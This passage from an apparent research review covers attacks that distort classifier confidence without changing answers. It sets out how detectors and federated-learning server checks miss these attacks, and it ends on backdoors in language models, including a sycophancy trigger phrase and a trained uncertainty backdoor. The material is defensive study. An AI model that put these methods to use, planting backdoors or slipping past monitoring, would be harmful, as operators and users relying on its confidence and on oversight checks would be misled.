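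| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

Every attack that lowered confidence in right answers made calibration much worse. Overconfidence attacks did little damage, as expected, since raising an accurate model's confidence can add only a little calibration error. In several cases they reduced the expected calibration error (ECE).

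For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the measured values are a little over 60% of the theoretical ceilings, which are 0.87 for underconfidence and 0.99 for maximum miscalibration. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the maximum miscalibration attack to the limited number of steps. The tie between the top two classes, mentioned earlier, also limits the damage. Mean confidence fell from 0.916 to 0.465 under the underconfidence attack and to 0.502 under maximum miscalibration, which a chart of average confidence would show.

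Model size had no clear effect on ECE. Across three ResNets and two vision transformers, maximum miscalibration attacks on CIFAR-100 produced ECEs between 0.531 and 0.616, though the larger models of each design took more queries to attack.

### Why lowering confidence takes fewer queries

On CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack on ResNet-50 took an average of 16 queries per image, and the underconfidence attack took 74. The median for overconfidence was a single query, because most images started so close to full confidence that the attack had nothing left to do. The lower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raising confidence is easier.

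The ten-point test described earlier gives a fairer comparison, because both directions start from the same level. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering confidence from 90% took 8.5 queries and raising it took 36.5. From 80%, the figures were 6.5 and 9.8.

Much of this happens because the softmax flattens near 1. The attacker changes the lead of the top class's score over the other classes combined, which equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a confidence of $p$. Going from 80% down to 70% takes a change of 0.54 in that lead, and going up to 90% takes 0.81, which is 1.5 times as much. The ratio of the query counts is also 1.5. From 90%, going down to 80% takes 0.81, going up to 99% takes 2.40, and no finite change reaches 100%.

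The softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the attack took 8.8 queries to lower the vision transformer's confidence from 80% and 55.8 to raise it. The attack tries random patches of altered pixels and keeps those that help. A random patch is probably more likely to spoil the features a model recognises than to improve them, which would make confidence easier to lower than to raise.

Lowering confidence makes the label harder to hold fixed, because it moves the input towards the decision boundary. Obadinma and colleagues had to remove the usual opening step of their query-based attack because it tended to change labels. In the version that uses the model's internals, blocking every update that would flip the label ruled out so many updates that the attack was weak. They got better results by applying only part of each update, and a much smaller part when lowering confidence than when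 raising it.

### On another model, the answers may change

An attacker who can't query the target may prepare the altered images on a different model. Obadinma and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to lower a vision transformer's confidence, then passed them to a ResNet-50. The ResNet's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.104 with the query-based attack and to 0.196 with the attack that used the transformer's internals. Both values are far below the 0.540 from a direct attack.

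They also tried the images on an ensemble that averages the two models. The internals-based attack lowered the ensemble's mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, but its ECE only rose from 0.028 to 0.048. They don't report accuracy for this test, but ECE is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so the ensemble's accuracy must have been at least 0.892 before the attack and at most 0.685 after it. The attack therefore caused at least one wrong answer for every five images. For the query-based attack, the same calculation gives a drop in accuracy of at least nine percentage points.

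The attacker kept the label fixed only on the model used to prepare the images. Against the ensemble, the confidence attack became a misclassification attack, which an accuracy monitor could detect. Galil and El-Yaniv's outside attacker avoided this problem by checking each altered image against the target's label, which requires access to the target.

### Attacks that don't need to cause an error

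Ledda and colleagues asked in 2023 whether an attacker can move uncertainty further by not trying to cause wrong answers. They used ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and measured uncertainty both by how much the repeated predictions varied and by how evenly the averaged probabilities were spread. One attack pushed all predictions towards the class the model already favoured. Another pushed them towards the most likely wrong class, so it had to cause an error to reach low uncertainty.

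The attack that didn't also have to change the label reduced uncertainty more, and accuracy did not decline. To cause a wrong answer, an attack has to move the input across the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Uncertainty rises before it falls, and the crossing uses up part of the permitted change. An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which had to cause errors and keep the variance low, succeeded 98% of the time but needed notably large changes.

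The advantage is clearest for small changes. At the largest size tested, 8/255 (about 0.03), every attack on the ensembles reduced the variance to around $10^{-6}$, including the one that caused errors. On models trained with dropout, the variance was still around $10^{-4}$. Part of the gap also arises because attacks designed to cause errors usually save an image once it fools the model, which is when uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues saved the least uncertain image instead, uncertainty fell steadily.

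They did not require the answers to stay the same, and in one experiment the answers changed completely. For models that label every pixel of a picture, the most effective attack pushed all pixels towards the most common class, usually "background". The uncertainty disappeared, even along the edges of objects, because the objects themselves disappeared from the model's output.

Ledda and colleagues (2023) found ensembles the least robust method, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) found them more resilient than single models. The 2023 attack only had to make five models agree, which an attacker can do by pushing them all towards the answer the ensemble already gives. The 2021 attack tried to reverse the confidence ranking of thousands of right and wrong answers, and it took one step per attempt, compared with 150 in 2023.

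### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, the standard defence against misclassification, trains a model to classify attacked images correctly. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They attacked 8,000 images per dataset, both to raise confidence and to lower it, and reported a signed ECE. This version of ECE omits the absolute values, so it is roughly accuracy minus mean confidence. Positive values mean underconfidence and negative values mean overconfidence.

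| Model | Accuracy | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked | 93% | +0.27 | +0.34 | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest-ranked | 87% | +0.09 | +0.22 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet, highest-ranked | 79% | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet, lowest-ranked | 53% | +0.11 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

Across all 23 models, lowering confidence moved the signed ECE by at most 0.18, and raising confidence moved it by at most 0.27. Both shifts are much smaller than the nearly 0.5 on the undefended ResNet-50, though the image sets and the sizes of the changes to the images differ. The attacks also allowed the answers to change. If lowering confidence also caused errors, accuracy fell too, and the signed ECE understates the drop in confidence.

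Ledda and colleagues explain the resistance with a proof for models that choose between two classes. Such a model is most uncertain at the boundary between the classes, so training that keeps attackers from reaching the boundary also keeps them from producing the greatest uncertainty. The same training makes the model less confident on ordinary inputs, so an attacker who wants high confidence starts further from that goal. The proof assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, and Ledda and colleagues offer it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

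The defence therefore comes with its own miscalibration. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model has a signed ECE of 0.27 before any attack. Obadinma and colleagues saw the same trade-off in three robust models on CIFAR-100. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the models' ECE only to between 0.209 and 0.248, but their ECE was already between 0.137 and 0.190, and they classified just 62% to 69% of images correctly.

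Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, concluded from one adversarially trained model that such training gives no significant protection. This may be because they measured ranking. If a model's confidences lie close together, small shifts can reverse their order without moving the average much. One of the 2024 results is consistent with this. Ledda and colleagues mixed in pictures of objects the models had never been trained on and raised the confidence on those pictures alone. For one robust model, the AUC for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones by their uncertainty fell from 0.840 to 0.348, worse than guessing. For the other five, it fell from above 0.8 to about 0.65.

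### Links between nodes can't be halved

The models in *The Confidence Trap* classify each node in a network, such as a scientific paper in a citation network, by its own features and those of its neighbours. Adding or removing a single link can be enough to change the label. When a change to an image flips the label, the attacker can make the change smaller, but that isn't possible here because a link between two nodes either exists or doesn't.

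A simple attack that picked the links with the most influence on confidence failed on 24 of 100 nodes. *The Confidence Trap* traces such failures to label flips, mostly on nodes where the model's confidence started around 0.55. To prevent these failures, the full method avoids links predicted to flip the label, tries to restore the label after a flip, and follows several candidate networks at once. It succeeded on all 100 nodes and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average, compared with 0.285 for the simple attack. The running time roughly doubled, from 4.9 to 9.5 seconds.

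Flipping links at random also succeeded on all 100 nodes. It took 2.1 seconds and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds of the full method's reduction. Accidentally changing the label therefore seems to be a problem mainly for an attacker who targets the most influential links.

The resulting ECEs are small compared with those for images. These are the values for underconfidence attacks on models calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant:

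| Dataset | No attack | Simple attack | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.069 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.100 |

The highest ECE for any dataset and calibration method is 0.162. If a calibrated model lost 0.36 of confidence on every node and kept the same answers, its ECE would be about 0.36. So in these tests, either confidence changed much less on the typical node than in the 100-node comparison, or accuracy fell along with confidence.

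*The Confidence Trap* states that accuracy was preserved but doesn't report the accuracy figures that would settle this. The published procedure also leaves room for doubt, because it checks the answer against the correct label, not the model's original answer. If the model starts with a wrong answer, the procedure as written pushes it toward the correct one, which would raise accuracy.

### What the attackers had to know

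The experiments gave their attackers different advantages, and few real attackers would have all of them.

| Attack | Answers held fixed? | Needs correct labels? | Needs model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Yes, apart from small shifts with dropout | Yes | No, but does more damage with them |
| Obadinma and colleagues, one direction | Yes, on the model attacked directly | No | No |
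| Obadinma and colleagues, maximum miscalibration | Yes, on the model attacked directly | Yes | No |
| Ledda and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| Ledda and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| *The Confidence Trap* | Intended, but without accuracy figures | Yes, as published | Yes |

Accuracy stays constant in these experiments because the attack discards any change that flips an answer, so constant accuracy doesn't show that an operator would have missed the attack.

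The image experiments also attacked whole test sets to produce the measured ECEs of 0.5 and 0.6, whereas a fraudster may control only a few inputs. Altering one answer out of $n$ can change the ECE by at most $2/n$, so an attacker who controls 1% of the inputs can raise it by at most 0.02.

Attacking a model without access to its internals also takes many queries. At 74 queries per image, the underconfidence attack on 500 CIFAR-100 pictures sent the model about 37,000 slightly different versions of them. In a real service, someone might notice that traffic. None of these experiments had an operator looking for signs of an attack, and the only monitoring came from three automatic detectors that Obadinma and colleagues ran on the altered images.

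## Do detectors of adversarial inputs catch confidence attacks?

Obadinma and colleagues ran three detectors on the images they had altered to attack ResNet-50. Each detector reduces an image to a set of measurements, then uses logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to examples, to tell clean images from attacked ones.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes the geometry around an image inside the model. Every layer of a neural network turns the image into a long list of numbers, its activations, and these are the coordinates of a point. If nearby points lie on something like a flat sheet, doubling the search radius finds about four times as many neighbours. If they fill a solid, it finds about eight times as many. LID estimates the dimension from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

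$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Attacked images tend to have a different LID from images that are clean or contain only random noise.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activations $a$ lie from those of the nearest class:

$$M = \min_c\,(a-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary around these averages. A departure counts for more in directions where clean images hardly vary.

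SpectralDefense breaks the image into waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and records the strength of each. Attacks often add fine patterns that ordinary photographs lack. The version in this test uses only the pixels, not the model.

These detectors look for traces that an attack leaves in the pixels or activations. They don't check whether the label has changed, and they have no clean copy of the image to compare. Their developers tested them on attacks that push images across a decision boundary, but a confidence attack can leave such traces too.

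### The 2024 test

The test used two kinds of attack, a black-box attack that only queries the model and a white-box attack that uses its internals. Each has an original version that causes misclassification and versions that Obadinma and colleagues adapted to change confidence. The tables give the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

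Black-box attacks:

| Images | Detector | Misclassification | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100 | SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 0.716 |
| Caltech-101 | LID | 0.702 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.586 |
| Caltech-101 | Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.818 |
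| Caltech-101 | SpectralDefense | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.518 | 0.569 |
| Traffic signs | LID | 0.863 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 0.955 | 0.837 | 0.744 | 0.856 |
| Traffic signs | SpectralDefense | 0.991 | 0.830 | 0.504 | 0.831 |

White-box attacks:

| Images | Detector | Misclassification | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
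| CIFAR-100 | LID | 0.937 | 0.645 | 0.887 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.831 | 0.967 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-100 | SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.942 | 0.648 |
| Caltech-101 | LID | 0.848 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.539 |
| Caltech-101 | Mahalanobis | 0.916 | 0.601 | 0.906 | 0.626 |
| Caltech-101 | SpectralDefense | 0.934 | 0.678 | 0.937 | 0.642 |
| Traffic signs | LID | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.946 | 0.870 |
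| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | SpectralDefense | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

In the black-box test, every confidence attack was harder to detect than the original attack. The AUC fell by more than 0.20 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. On CIFAR-100, LID performed close to chance against the underconfidence attack, while Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.902.

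The white-box results are more mixed. Overconfidence attacks were almost as easy to detect as misclassification attacks, with average AUCs of 0.938 and 0.953. On Caltech-101, LID and SpectralDefense even did slightly better against overconfidence. On traffic signs, every white-box attack was fairly easy to detect, and SpectralDefense reached 0.990 against maximum miscalibration. (The true figure may be higher still. Obadinma and colleagues list an accuracy of 99.9% beside it, which on a balanced test would require an AUC of at least 0.998, so the two numbers may have changed places.)

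Some of the easily detected attacks also did little damage. The white-box overconfidence attack on CIFAR-100 raised the ECE only from 0.052 to 0.072. But on Caltech-101 the white-box underconfidence attack did slightly more damage than the black-box one, and LID and Mahalanobis distance were worse at detecting it.

Even an AUC of 0.902 may be too low for practical use. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance detector correctly identified 98.9% of images as clean or attacked in the test with black-box misclassification attacks, but only 80.5% in the test with underconfidence attacks. If an attacker alters 100 of 10,000 images and the detector is equally accurate on clean and attacked ones, it catches 99 misclassification attacks and raises 109 false alarms. If the attacks are underconfidence attacks, it catches about 80 and raises about 1,930 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 25 is real.

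Obadinma and colleagues also looked at heat maps that mark the parts of an image that matter most to the model's decision. They picked images for which an attack had changed the model's confidence by at least ten points and saw little or no difference in the maps, especially after overconfidence attacks.

### Why detection gets harder

Galil and El-Yaniv argued that confidence attacks are harder to detect because they need smaller changes. In the 2024 test, the confidence attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, which is also the default limit for the original black-box attack. But attacks with the same limit can make changes of very different sizes, and Obadinma and colleagues don't report how large the changes were.

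The attacks' settings suggest that their perturbations differed greatly in size. To avoid flipping labels, the white-box underconfidence attack dropped 95% of each update, while the overconfidence attack dropped 20%. Each attack took ten steps of about 0.02. If each step of the underconfidence attack changed a fresh 5% of the pixel values, those values moved by at most 0.01 on average across the image. Under the overconfidence attack, most values could reach the limit of 0.05. Neither attack changed any labels, yet the detectors' average AUC was 0.758 for underconfidence and 0.938 for overconfidence.

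The results for SpectralDefense also suggest that changes to the pixels affect detection more than crossing the decision boundary does. This detector doesn't use the model, so crossing a boundary can affect it only through the changes to the image. Its AUC still dropped from 1.000 to 0.705 when the black-box attack on CIFAR-100 switched to underconfidence. The original attack begins by covering the image with thin vertical stripes, a regular pattern that should stand out in a frequency analysis. Obadinma and colleagues removed this step, so the missing stripes may explain part of the drop.

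In the black-box overconfidence attack, there was often little to detect. The median attack stopped after a single query on all three image sets, so at least half of the "attacked" images differed from the originals by a single patch of pixels or not at all. An unaltered image outranks a random clean one only half the time. If a share $s$ of the attacked images is unaltered, even a perfect detector has an AUC of only

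$$(1-s)\cdot 1 + s\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

With half the images unaltered, that is 0.75. The measured average was 0.647, so much of the apparent failure may come from images that the attacker barely touched, and whose confidence barely moved. (Many of the failed attacks in *The Confidence Trap* likewise left the network unchanged.)

An attack doesn't seem to have to cross the decision boundary to be detected, since the detectors easily caught the white-box overconfidence attack. The boundary matters indirectly, because it limits how much an underconfidence attack can change the image. Crossing it could still have a separate effect on the activations that LID and Mahalanobis distance use. Testing this would require comparing two attacks that change the image by the same amount, with only one allowed to flip the label.

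Another possible explanation is that the detectors were trained on the wrong kind of attack. Obadinma and colleagues don't say whether the attacked images used for training came from the misclassification attack or from the confidence attack under test. If it was the misclassification attack, retraining the detectors on confidence attacks might make them much better.

The accuracy figures give a hint. SpectralDefense was right on 65.5% of the CIFAR-100 images in the black-box underconfidence test. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.705 allows an accuracy of about 65% at the best possible threshold. A detector trained only on the misclassification attack, which it caught every time, would probably have set its threshold too high for the fainter one. So either the detector had seen confidence attacks in training, or its threshold was adjusted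 for each test. (The figures for LID and Mahalanobis distance are somewhat flattering, since Obadinma and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best.)

One of Obadinma and colleagues' defences also suggests that training on examples of confidence attacks doesn't solve the problem. The defence was trained on clean images, images attacked to lower confidence and images attacked to raise it, and it adjusts a model's confidence according to which type an image appears to be. After a maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.617 with this defence and 0.643 with ordinary temperature scaling. The researchers partly attribute the small benefit to the difficulty of recognising which attack had occurred.

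The best-supported explanation is that confidence attacks often leave smaller or different traces in the image than attacks on answers do. This depends on how the attacker changes the image, and it isn't true of every attack that leaves the predicted label unchanged.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

A simpler detector would flag any input on which the model is unusually uncertain. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this idea on Dirichlet-based models, which seemed well suited to it because they output a count of evidence for each class instead of a single list of probabilities. Counts of 50 and 50 mean that the training data contained many similar cases, split evenly between the two classes. Counts of 1 and 1 give the same probabilities but mean that the training data contained almost nothing similar. If an attacked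 image is unlike the training data, its counts should be low.

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked four models to cause wrong answers, then used the models' uncertainty to separate attacked images from clean ones. They measured the separation by the area under the precision-recall curve, not the ROC curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores 0.5 and the worst possible ranking scores about 0.31. On CIFAR-10, small attacks gave scores between 0.47 and 0.67. The researchers had expected larger attacks to be easier to detect, but the largest gave scores between 0.31 and 0.43. The models were more certain about most of the attacked images than about clean ones.

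However, two of the models did better against a weaker attack, and one detected large changes to sensor readings from electric motors almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Standard adversarial training made the models' answers more robust but didn't improve detection.

These results weaken Galil and El-Yaniv's argument that a misclassified input may give itself away through low confidence.

An alarm of this kind is even less suited to confidence attacks. An overconfidence attack makes the input look safer. An underconfidence attack sets off the alarm, but a system that responds by passing the case to a person does what the attacker wanted. Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty. One model had never been trained on photographs of house numbers, and it could use its uncertainty to distinguish them from familiar objects fairly well, with a score of 0.828. Under the largest attack,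 the score dropped to 0.154.

### Comparing confidence before and after compression

An attack often depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which blurring or compressing the image may disturb. A detector can therefore run the model on the image before and after altering it slightly, then compare the outputs. It doesn't need the correct label or a clean copy of the image.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a detector of this type with six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. It records how often the label stays the same and how much the confidence $c$ changes on average,

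$$D = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\bigl|c - c^{(k)}\bigr|,$$

where $c^{(k)}$ is the confidence after alteration $k$. A combined score gives equal weight to the two.

In tests of misclassification attacks on 14 CIFAR-10 models, with pixel changes of at most 2/255 (about 0.008), the combined score separated clean from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83. The model's ordinary confidence had an AUC of 0.37, so the model again tended to give attacked images higher confidence than clean ones. On clean data, the combined score was worse than ordinary confidence at finding the model's mistakes, and it made the model 8 to 15 times slower to run. A company would therefore have reason to use it only if it were worried about attacks.

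Kalita and Singh didn't test an attack that keeps the label fixed, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of such a detector on confidence attacks. One of their theorems does suggest what to expect from the part that counts label changes. If the top class leads the runner-up by a score of $\gamma$, and an alteration shifts the scores by $\Delta$, the label can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

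In the earlier photograph, "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0, so a shift of 0.71 can change the label. After an overconfidence attack raises the lead to 3.0, changing the label takes a shift of at least 2.12. If blurring doesn't undo the attack, the label is more stable than before, and the attacked image looks safer than the clean one on this part of the score. An underconfidence attack that cuts the lead to 0.2 has the opposite effect, because a shift of 0.14 can then change the label. But a small shift can also change the label of any clean image on which the model is unsure.

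The change in confidence, $D$, could reveal attacks in both directions, as long as the alterations undo part of the attack. There is some evidence that compression does. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. The attacks reversed the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers without changing a character of any answer. JPEG compression at quality 50 removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move confidence. The researchers tested compression as a defence, but did not check whether the change in confidence would reveal the attack.

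Whether compression would reveal a confidence attack depends on how much compression changes confidence on clean images. For the convolutional networks that Kalita and Singh tested with a newly trained final layer, the average $D$ was 0.057 to 0.075 on CIFAR-10 and 0.023 to 0.030 on a set of larger photographs. Suppose an attack lowers confidence by 0.20. If compression reverses a quarter of that, the resulting change of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from the normal changes on CIFAR-10. If it reverses two thirds, the change of 0.13 would be much easier to spot. This is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different models and different strengths of compression.

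An attacker who knows about the detector can also design the changes to survive compression and blurring. Kalita and Singh found that such changes evaded their detector but caused far fewer wrong answers. An attacker who only wants to move confidence may lose less of the attack's effect. Randomised smoothing averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of an image. In the few cases where Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried it, it appeared to withstand attacks designed without it in mind but failed against attacks designed to defeat it.

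A second model is another possible check. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked independently trained models to judge whether the first model's answers were right. On clean images, these judgements separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.655. On images altered to fool only the first model, the average was still 0.571, while the first model's own confidence had an AUC of around 0.05. A large disagreement between the two models could therefore be a warning sign. But the second model's AUC fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query its scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had access to its internals.

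## Attacks during training and the checks they passed

The detectors described so far look for signs that an input was altered. An attacker who interferes with a model's training can distort its confidence on unaltered inputs, which leaves those detectors nothing to find. The people who run the training also have checks, but most test accuracy or monitor the training process, and few measure confidence.

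### Many devices, one model

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each of them trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates and starts the next round.

Since the server sees neither the data nor the local training, a malicious participant can send back whatever it likes. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) showed that a single participant could make the shared model misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence. Servers have three usual checks against this:

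- They measure the shared model's accuracy on labelled validation data.
- They compare updates, because a saboteur's update tends to point in an unusual direction.
- They replace the plain average with an aggregation rule that discounts or drops suspicious updates.

### Rescaled scores

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, attacked the shared model's calibration while trying to preserve its accuracy. Their attack works because multiplying every score by the same positive number before the softmax changes the confidence but keeps the scores in the same order, so the answer stays the same. For the earlier photograph, halving all three scores lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.66 to 0.50, and doubling them raises it to 0.86.

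The malicious devices rescale the scores only while they train. If they shrink the scores, the model seems less confident during training than it really is, so training pushes the scores further apart. The server later uses the scores at their normal size, so the model is overconfident. Stretching the scores during training makes the model underconfident instead.

The attack does more than rescale the finished model's scores. Distorted training changes the model's parameters, which can reorder the scores on some inputs, and updates from the honest devices push the parameters in a different direction. At best, the attack preserves overall accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that each answer stays the same. Lee and colleagues report accuracy but not how many individual answers changed.

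They tested it with 50 devices, 13 of them malicious, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs. The server drew five devices at random in each of 100 rounds. The table gives averages over five runs for the strongest setting in each direction. Mean confidence is calculated from their accuracy and signed ECE. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply.

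| Images | Attack | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 91.6% | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| MNIST | Underconfidence | 91.4% | 0.053 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| MNIST | Overconfidence | 91.1% | 0.050 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 68.6% | 0.016 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Underconfidence | 68.3% | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Overconfidence | 67.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
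| CIFAR-100 | None | 36.2% | 0.156 | 0.52 | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Underconfidence | 35.4% | 0.116 | 0.38 | 2.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Overconfidence | 37.6% | 0.382 | 0.76 | 4.15 |

On CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack raised the ECE by 145%, while accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. The underconfidence attack improved calibration, lowering the ECE on the same images, because the unattacked model was already badly overconfident.

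The effect grew with the number of attackers, while accuracy hardly changed. With 10% of the devices malicious, the signed ECE already differed from that of an honest run, and with 40% it had moved by 18 to 19 percentage points in either direction.

### What the server's checks missed

The attack evaded the accuracy check, as it was designed to. On CIFAR-10, attacked and honest runs had almost the same accuracy throughout training.

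Lee and colleagues also say that operators typically monitor accuracy or loss, and their results suggest that loss would have worked better than accuracy. The overconfidence attack raised loss by about half on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, though the underconfidence attack barely changed it. A server has no honest run to compare with, so a loss of 4.15 might not look wrong. But the labelled images used to measure accuracy can also be used to measure ECE, and a model that is 76% confident on average and right 38% of the time is miscalibrated whatever an honest run would have looked like. Lee and colleagues rightly object that representative labelled data are rare once a model is in use, but accuracy monitoring has the same problem.

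Each malicious update pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that honest training would have produced. Their cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means two updates point the same way and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Updates with added noise, or from training on deliberately wrong labels, scored 0.31 or less. The attacked models' internal representations differed from an honest model's by about as much as those of two honest runs with different random seeds differ from each other.

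The aggregation rules gave a less tidy result:

- FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point the same way as one the server computes from its own trusted data. It kept accuracy fairly high and weakened the overconfidence attack, but the underconfidence attack still left the model strongly underconfident.
- FoolsGold discounts devices whose updates are too alike, and MultiKrum keeps the updates closest to the others. Under both, accuracy fell below about 50% and calibration still shifted in the attacker's direction.

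An operator using either of the last two rules would have noticed that something was wrong, but would probably have suspected the rule itself. The set-up also made it hard for these rules to succeed. Only 26% of the devices were malicious, but the server drew five at a time, so attackers would have held a majority in about one round in ten, and a rule that trusts the majority can't work in those rounds.

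Recalibrating the finished model with up to 500 labelled examples didn't consistently restore its calibration either, even with ordinary temperature scaling, which helped most. Temperature scaling would have undone a pure rescaling, so this is another sign that the attack changes more than the scale.

These tests compare the attack with crude sabotage, but an attacker who wants wrong answers can be much subtler. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes a participant who replaces the shared model with one that is equally accurate on its main task but misbehaves on a subtask the participant chose. The participant can also train the replacement to evade defences. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal that attack either. The experiments of Lee and colleagues therefore show that a confidence attack can pass the server's checks, but not that it passes them more easily than a careful attack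 on answers.

### Heartbeats, cars and text

Lee and colleagues simulated three applications. In the first, devices jointly trained a model to recognise irregular heartbeats, and a clinician reviewed every case where the model's confidence was below 0.9. The overconfidence attack raised the number of wrong answers that skipped review from 250 to 1,812. The underconfidence attack raised the number of correct answers sent for review from 1,647 to 8,465.

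The paper's abstract describes the 7.2-fold rise as an increase in missed critical cases in healthcare or false alarms in driving, but the figure comes only from the heartbeat test. It also includes every wrong answer that nobody reviewed, some of which may have been healthy heartbeats labelled abnormal. The paper reports that accuracy stayed largely unchanged across the applications but gives no accuracy figure for the heartbeat test.

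The driving experiment used a model that draws boxes around objects in street scenes. It considers 100 candidate boxes per picture and keeps a box if the probability of "no object" is below a threshold. The underconfidence attack filled the picture with boxes, and the overconfidence attack removed nearly all of them. Changing the model's confidence changes its answer here because the confidence determines which boxes it keeps. If the detector finds no cars on a busy street, anyone testing it on labelled scenes would see that it has lost accuracy.

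The same applies to the third case, in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued a passage about Abraham Lincoln. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities. With flattened probabilities, GPT-2 picked unlikely words more often, and the text broke down into repetition and stray symbols. A reader would notice this without a calibration test. The heartbeat monitor is the only one of the three applications where the attack does its damage while the answers look normal.

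### A backdoor for uncertainty

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names Lima as the capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Testers who don't know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger the backdoor.

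Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor that targets confidence. They trained four open language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When the trigger was present, the models were to spread their probability almost evenly over the options but keep the same favourite. Without it, they were to behave as before. The test used questions from a fifth dataset, with six options each. These are the results for a trigger that consists of a short piece of inserted text:

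| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 62.6% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0% | 53.2% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Yi-34B | 73.8% | 76.8% | 97.2% |

An attack counted as a success if uncertainty rose at all, by however little.

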